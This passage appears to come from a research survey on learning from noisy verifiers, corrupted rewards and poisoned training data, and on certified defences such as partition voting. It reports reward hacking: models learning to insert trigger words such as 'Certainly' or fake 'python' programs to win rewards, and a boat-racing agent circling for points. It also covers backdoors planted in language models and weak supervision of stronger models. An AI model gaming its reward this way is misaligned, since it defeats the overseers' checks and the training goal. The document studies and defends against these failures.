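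*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak score of 0.892 on programming tests when both error rates were 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because most come from a single run and a peak score doesn't show whether the model got worse later. The peak was also still 0.781 when both rates were 50%, where the verdicts contain no information.

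Results from one family of models may also be misleading. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which entirely random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why. One suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

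Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found much more damage. They re-examined a data set in which all the answer keys were supposedly wrong, and found that at least 16% were correct. When they removed these and trained a model on the rest, it scored 8 to 10% lower than a model trained on clean data, and no higher than one rewarded only for formatting its answers properly. With half of the keys wrong, several improved algorithms, including the correction by Cai and colleagues that uses only the false-negative rate, did about as well as plain GRPO.

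This doesn't contradict the theory of random errors, because a wrong key causes a different kind of error. When a problem's key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong one, so J is negative for that problem. If 10% of the keys are wrong, J can still be close to 0.9 on average, and a correction based on the average error rates doesn't fix those problems. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were also particularly harmful, since they came from the same model's mistakes. But ordinary human errors did damage too. Zhu and Kang had to fix 372 of the 600 database queries they checked from a popular training set, and models trained on the original queries were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

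### Errors that the model can trigger

In supervised learning, the data are fixed before training begins, so the model can't change how often labels are wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that the checker judges. The checker's error rates are averages over these answers, so they change as the model changes.

Suppose a checker is always right except that it accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly". At first the model uses this word in 1% of its answers, and 20% of its answers are correct, both with and without the word. The false-positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99, so the checker is nearly perfect by Rad and colleagues' formula. But answers with the word always get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0.2 on average, so training makes the model use the word more often. Once every answer contains it, the false-positive rate is 100%, J is 0, and correct answers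 get the same reward as incorrect ones.

The total variation bound fails for the same reason. The checker's average verdict on a model's answers differs from the model's true accuracy by at most the share of those answers that the checker misjudges. This share is 0.8% for the original model, but a guarantee for the trained model must cover every model that training could produce, and the share is close to 100% for some of them.

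*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested errors of this kind. They trained models on long sums with decimals and added errors to an accurate checker. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. When the checker accepted every answer containing "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model started writing pretend programs with made-up outputs, and its accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for the accurate checker.

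The outcome seems to depend on how often the model produces the trigger at the start and whether answers with the trigger are more or less accurate than others. Common triggers cause collapse if they go with wrong answers and a plateau if they go with correct ones. Rare triggers that go with wrong answers tend to disappear before they do any harm.

The checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how well the trained model will perform. In one experiment, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the right one. When Egashira and colleagues limited the fault to one side, the checker made fewer errors, but the model ended up worse, probably because it learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

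False negatives did much less harm. One checker rejected every answer in English, and at first nearly all the answers were in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic.

Similar failures happen with checkers that nobody has sabotaged. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model served as the checker, and the model being trained ended up replying "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. But not every false positive is exploitable. In another study, weak programming tests accepted many wrong programs but hardly reduced the model's accuracy on new problems, apparently because it didn't learn to produce such programs more often.

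### When the reward itself is corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already described this problem in general terms. Their agent moves between states, each of which has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. In one of their examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but it lost every race.

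They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the truth. They prove that if any corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption hides the change, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other. Kearns and Li's argument about malicious noise is similar.

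Limiting the amount of corruption helps surprisingly little. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with two corrupt states in which the agent can reach and stay in any state and find plenty of genuine rewards. With 100 states, an agent can still lose 0.99 of a possible 1 per step, because it explores and then stays in the state that looks best, which may be corrupt. Even an agent that treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can lose this much. In supervised learning, by contrast, changing 2% of the examples lowers accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points.

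Everitt and colleagues propose richer feedback as a remedy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence against which to check a high reward observed in a corrupt state. Richer feedback lets the agent also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example through a person's careful evaluation or from stories about how people behave. If at most q states corrupt what the agent observes there, and the agent can observe a given state's reward from more than 2q states, a majority vote gives the true reward. With one corrupt state, observations from three states are enough. An observation from a single state known to be safe is also enough. If either condition holds for every state, the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero.

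The vote works only if most viewpoints are free of error. That condition is plausible for a faulty sensor, but less so for several language models judging the same answer, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Egashira and colleagues tried something close to the single safe viewpoint by switching to the accurate checker at regular intervals. Using it at one step in ten was enough to turn plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it at every other step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

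### Learning from a weaker model

People may one day have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues studied a version of this problem in 2023. As *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes, they trained strong student models such as GPT-4 on labels from weaker teachers such as a fine-tuned GPT-2, and the students consistently did better than their teachers. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzle with a student whose accuracy rises from 60% to 75% after learning from a teacher that is 70% accurate.

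The teacher's labels depend only on the inputs, so training penalises the student only for disagreeing with the teacher. If the student could be any function, the one with the lowest penalty would copy the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. The student can therefore outperform the teacher only where it can't or doesn't fit the teacher's labels.

For squared error, we can calculate the improvement. Suppose two patients both have a true risk score of 1, and the teacher scores them 1.5 and 0.9. The student can't distinguish the patients, so it learns to give both the average of the teacher's scores, 1.2.

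| | Squared error, summed over both patients |
|---|---|
| Teacher against the truth | 0.26 |
| Student against the teacher | 0.18 |
| Student against the truth | 0.08 |

If the student's possible predictions form a flat space that contains the truth, then by Pythagoras's theorem the student's error is the teacher's error minus the misfit between student and teacher. The student removes the part of the teacher's error that differs between the two patients and keeps the overestimate of 0.2 that applies to both. *From Linear to Nonlinear* cites a theory in which the student improves because it can't fit the teacher's mistakes, and work showing that the gain grows with the misfit.

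A student may also fail to fit what the teacher got right, so misfit isn't always good. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways a student can do better than its teacher in simple models. It can smooth out an overfitted teacher's predictions, it can have a built-in bias towards solutions closer to the truth, or it can learn easy features from the teacher and rely on its own earlier training for hard ones. *Great Models Think Alike* similarly attributes the gain to differences in what the student and teacher have learned. The gain isn't guaranteed, and in one model that *From Linear to Nonlinear* mentions, the student goes from generalising well to guessing at random as the conditions change.

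The structure of the teacher's errors therefore matters more than their number. A student can average away errors that look random to it, as with symmetric noise, but if the teacher approves every confident answer, a strong student can easily learn that rule and will inherit the mistake. These experiments use a fixed set of labels. If the weak model instead scored whatever the strong model wrote, the strong model could learn to write answers that the weak model wrongly scores highly, as it can with any other checker.

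## What can be guaranteed about a system trained on partly untrusted data?

A developer who can't rule out poisoning may still be able to prove something about the finished system. A limit on all learners is one that no training method can beat. For example, if an adversary can replace 1% of the examples, no learner that gives fixed answers can guarantee an error rate below 2%. A bound on average risk applies to one training method and limits its risk averaged over all future inputs. A certificate applies to a single prediction and guarantees that it would have been the same after any changes to the training data, up to a given number.

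The difference matters to the people who receive the predictions. A patient who learns that a model is wrong 2% of the time doesn't know whether their own diagnosis is one of the errors. With a certificate, the patient would know how hard it would have been for an attacker to change that diagnosis, but the next patient's certificate might be much weaker.

### Certificates from a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates from a majority vote, much like the one Hanneke and colleagues use against targeted poisoning.

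1. A fixed hash function turns each training example into a number, which assigns the example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. The developer trains one model on each part.
3. For a new input, every model votes and the most common answer wins.
4. The certificate is half the gap between the top two answers, rounded down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, one first subtracts 1 from the gap.)

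The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to parts in rotation, an attacker could insert one at the start and shift all the others into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds.

Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380. Adding or removing an example affects one part, and so at most one vote. After 119 additions or removals, the vote is at worst 501 to 499, and the answer does not change. Altering an example can change two votes, because the altered version may have a different hash and so move from one part to another. The answer is therefore guaranteed against only 59 alterations. If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can assign examples to parts by their inputs alone, and the guarantee then covers 119 label changes.

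The developer doesn't need clean data to use this method. If an attacker has already inserted 100 examples and the certificate is 119, models trained without those examples would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't have worked without poisoned training data.

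Accuracy falls because each model is trained on so little data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10). The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Data and attack | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
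|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, additions and removals | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits, additions and removals | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs, additions and removals | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs, additions and removals | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs, additions and removals | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Photographs, label changes only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

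With 3,000 parts, each model learns from about 20 digits and is right only half the time, but the vote is still right 93% of the time. On photographs, the vote of 50 models is only 70% accurate, far below the 95% that Mixup reached with a fifth of the labels wrong. Nine changes are also only 0.018% of the training set. The results in the last row are much better because the attacker can change only labels, so all the models can share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images.

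A certificate doesn't show that an answer is correct. In case M, where half of the positives are missing from a disease register, each of 1,000 models with enough data would learn to predict "healthy" after a positive test. The vote would be unanimous and the certificate would cover about 500 changes, but the answer would be wrong for 90% of these patients. The certificate would still be valid, because it only covers data sets that differ from the register by a few hundred records, while the missing diagnoses affect more than a quarter of all records.

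### Getting more from the same data

Several later methods try to certify more changes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses overlapping parts, so each example helps train several models. *Run-Off Election* (2023), by Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, adds a second vote between the two leading answers. Suppose 40 of 100 models vote for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 30 for various other animals. Without a run-off, an attacker needs to switch about 5 votes from "cat" to "dog" for "dog" to win. If 25 of the 30 remaining models prefer "cat" to "dog", "cat" wins the run-off 65 to 35, and the attacker needs to switch about 15. The attacker could also eliminate "cat" in the first round or get another animal into the second, so the certificate is based on whichever route needs the fewest changes.

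With 50 parts and up to 20 changes, Rezaei and colleagues raised certified accuracy on the photographs to 47.6%, from 19.9% with overlapping parts. Most of the gain came from training 32 models on each part and averaging them. The run-off added at most 3.7 percentage points.

Voting may already be close to the best possible defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, then no defence using N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit, because the developer can split the data into about N/n parts that are each just large enough to learn from. If the conjecture is true, much better certificates will require models that learn from fewer examples.

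The certificates can also be too pessimistic. The standard calculation assumes that one bad example is enough to change a model's vote, even if the model learned from thousands. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many label changes each model can withstand, then finds the fewest that could overturn the vote. On the photographs, the median certificate covered 219 label changes with 10 parts, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts. A single model trained on all the data did even better in several experiments, which suggests that splitting the data into very many parts can reduce robustness. But the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it covers only label changes.

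*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) presents a method that works without voting. The method computes a range containing every parameter value that training could reach under a given attack, then checks whether any model in that range would give a different answer. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, these ranges can become too wide to be useful within a few training steps, especially with many classes.

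Splitting works badly when examples depend on one another. Dividing a network of linked documents into separate parts removes many of the links. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that with 100 parts, a plain vote was only a little over 20% accurate. Additional training methods generally restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%. But when an attacker could change both labels and links, there were hardly any useful certificates against even one change.

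### Certificates for language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and changing an early token can change everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have an ensemble vote on each token before continuing. They distinguish stability, where an attacker can't change the output at all, from validity, where an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is easier to certify and is often what a developer cares about, since most changes in wording are harmless.

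In their largest experiment, they split 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. In the median case, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool, which is almost the most that 500 votes can certify. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on one graphics processor, although a developer with enough processors could run the models in parallel.

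Guarantees are harder to obtain for free text. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences into 20 parts and trained ensembles of three different models. For the smallest model, with run-off voting, the part of an answer guaranteed to stay the same averaged 8.1 tokens with one change to the training data and 0.8 tokens with nine. Guarantees against a specific harmful continuation covered more of the answer, about 9 tokens with nine changes when a simpler vote was used.

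They also tried a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preferences. In the worst case, it succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the ensemble. An ensemble of 20 models can certify at most about 10 changes, so this result is evidence about one attack, not a guarantee.

None of these certificates covers pretraining. All 500 models in the tool experiment started as copies of the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could be in every copy and make them all vote for the attacker's answer. A developer would need about 500 models, each pretrained separately on 1/500 of the text, to certify an answer against 250 inserted documents. The total training cost might not rise much, but every model would be far weaker, and each answer would require running all of them.

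### Certifying that an answer is correct

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger guarantee. Its learner attaches a budget η to each prediction. The prediction is correct if some model in the class labels every clean example correctly and the adversary has corrupted at most a share η of the training set.

For each test input, the learner finds the fewest training mistakes made by any model that predicts 1, and the fewest made by any model that predicts 0. Suppose that, out of 10,000 training examples, the best model that predicts "ill" for a patient makes 40 mistakes and the best model that predicts "healthy" makes 300. The learner answers "ill" with a budget of 299 examples, or 2.99%. The true rule makes no mistakes on clean data, so if the adversary altered at most 299 examples, the true rule makes at most 299 mistakes on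 the altered data. It therefore can't be one of the models that predict "healthy", because each of those makes at least 300. If the two numbers of mistakes are equal, the learner abstains.

A program that always answers "healthy" is stable, because no change to the training data affects its answers. But Balcan and colleagues would accept those answers as reliable only if the class contained no other rule.

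They also prove that no learner with this guarantee can be confident about more inputs. As with nasty noise, an adversary can make the true rule and a rival rule fit equally well if the two disagree on at most a fraction 2η of the training examples. The learner must then abstain wherever the two rules disagree. For linear boundaries with 9 input features, evenly spread inputs and 1% poisoned data, the bound guarantees that the learner can be confident about more than 80% of inputs. With 230 or more features, it no longer guarantees that the learner can be confident about any inputs.

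The assumption that some model is always right is strong, and it fails in the medical example, where 10% of patients with a positive test are healthy. Balcan and colleagues extend their result to such cases, but a confident answer can then be wrong if every accurate model in the class is also wrong about that input.

Large neural networks cause a different problem. Blum and Saless (2024) point out in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* that a learner has to abstain on a new input if two models fit the training data perfectly but disagree on that input. Two such models nearly always exist for a network that can memorise any labels. Their remedy is to assume that the true rule is simple. Suppose 20 points lie on a line, the left ten labelled 1 and the right ten labelled 0. A rule that switches once fits them all. A rule that labels a new point in the middle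 of the left group 0, and makes at most two mistakes on the 20 points, must switch at least three times. The answer 1 is therefore correct if the adversary added at most two points and the true rule switches fewer than three times. For a large network, it isn't clear what measure of simplicity would make such an assumption believable.

The general method also takes a lot of computation, because it must search the model class again for each test input. For a neural network, this means retraining it each time. Balcan and colleagues have an efficient algorithm for linear separators, and Blum and Saless have faster ones for a few special cases.

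### A safety argument written out

Most claims about a deployed system concern its average harm. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model does little more harm per case than the best model in its class. The total variation bound supports this claim, given five premises:

1. The loss measures the harm that each prediction causes.
2. The clean distribution P matches the cases the model will meet in use.
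3. Corruption has changed at most a share η of the training examples.
4. The loss lies between 0 and B.
5. Training reaches a risk within ε of the lowest possible on the corrupted distribution.

The model's average harm is therefore at most 2Bη + ε above the best achievable. With B = 1, η = 1% and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.03.

Incident records and experts' lists of hazards can show how heavily the loss should weight each kind of mistake. If the loss only counts errors, the model can satisfy the bound and still make a rare mistake that deletes a customer's files.

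The best evidence about a model's harm in deployment is a random sample of real cases with carefully checked labels, repeated as conditions change. If the cases in use differ from P by a total variation distance D, the model's average harm can be up to B·D higher than its clean risk. An attacker who knows a trigger can raise D by sending the trigger more often.

Records of where data came from can support a corruption budget η even against an adversary. If a hospital's own protected systems supplied 99% of the data and outsiders uploaded the rest, η is at most 1%, provided nobody tampered with the hospital's systems and its own data are accurate. An auditor can check that accuracy by examining a random sample. If 300 random records contain no errors, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But this only covers errors that the auditor can recognise, and a random audit is as unlikely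 to find a few poisoned documents as a random test is to find a rare trigger.

A developer who knows the corruption kernel, for instance from a trusted sample, can correct the loss and remove the 2Bη term. If the developer knows neither the corruption budget nor the kernel, the argument gives no guarantee, because the records alone don't determine which predictions are right.

A developer can often cap the largest possible loss, B, instead of estimating it. If a payments assistant can't transfer more than $1,000 at a time, and the only harm is losing that money, B is $1,000. With η = 1%, poisoning adds at most $20 to the average loss per transfer. Without a cap, even a tiny share of poisoned examples could cause unlimited average harm.

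**Training.** This premise is the hardest to support for a neural network, because usually nobody can compute the lowest risk in its class. A low training loss isn't evidence, since the network may have memorised the data. If training misses the lowest risk by an unknown amount, the guarantee is off by an unknown amount too. The developer can instead bound the model's clean risk using a large held-out sample from the same source, with the same limit on corruption. If the model's average loss on that sample is 0.05, its clean risk is at most about 0.05 + Bη. This bound holds however badly training went, but it doesn't compare the model with the best one available.

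A trusted test sample is better still, because the developer can use it to estimate the error rate without a corruption budget or any assumption about training. If a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 random, correctly labelled cases from deployment, its error rate is about 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. I would therefore use the poisoning bounds for average error mainly where trusted labels are too scarce for such a test. Neither approach will detect a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the sample. A voting certificate can still protect an individual answer then, but it requires a corruption budget and a trustworthy training pipeline.

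### What official guidance recommends

NIST sorts its advice by the type of attack. Attacks that degrade a whole model usually show up in standard measures such as accuracy, so NIST suggests monitoring those measures. It also describes ways to prevent the damage, including removing suspicious examples before training, voting among several models and using trimmed losses. One older method removes an example if adding it to the training set lowers the model's accuracy. Examples that plant a backdoor could easily pass this test because they barely change accuracy on clean data.

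NIST also discusses clean-label attacks, in which the attacker controls the inputs but not their labels. In malware detection, for example, attackers can submit files to a shared database, and antivirus software then labels them. An auditor who checks only whether the labels are correct would miss such an attack.

NIST says that once a data set has been cleaned, security tools can record its origin and show whether anyone has altered it. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, recommends using digital signatures, encryption and trusted infrastructure, and tracking where data came from. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which co-wrote the guidance, lists the main risks as the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. These measures mostly support the premises about the budget and deployment.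 A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but the file may already have been poisoned.

If an attack gets through anyway, the developer may be able to work out what triggers it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who choose a secret rule for which inputs are triggers and teach it to a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Kaneko proves that a defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs as the attacker used can recover a good approximation of the rule by repeating the attacker's training procedure. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

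Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this result. The attack and its reconstruction both worked when the secret was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn. The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the model's weights directly. It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which they may not get until after the backdoor has done some harm.
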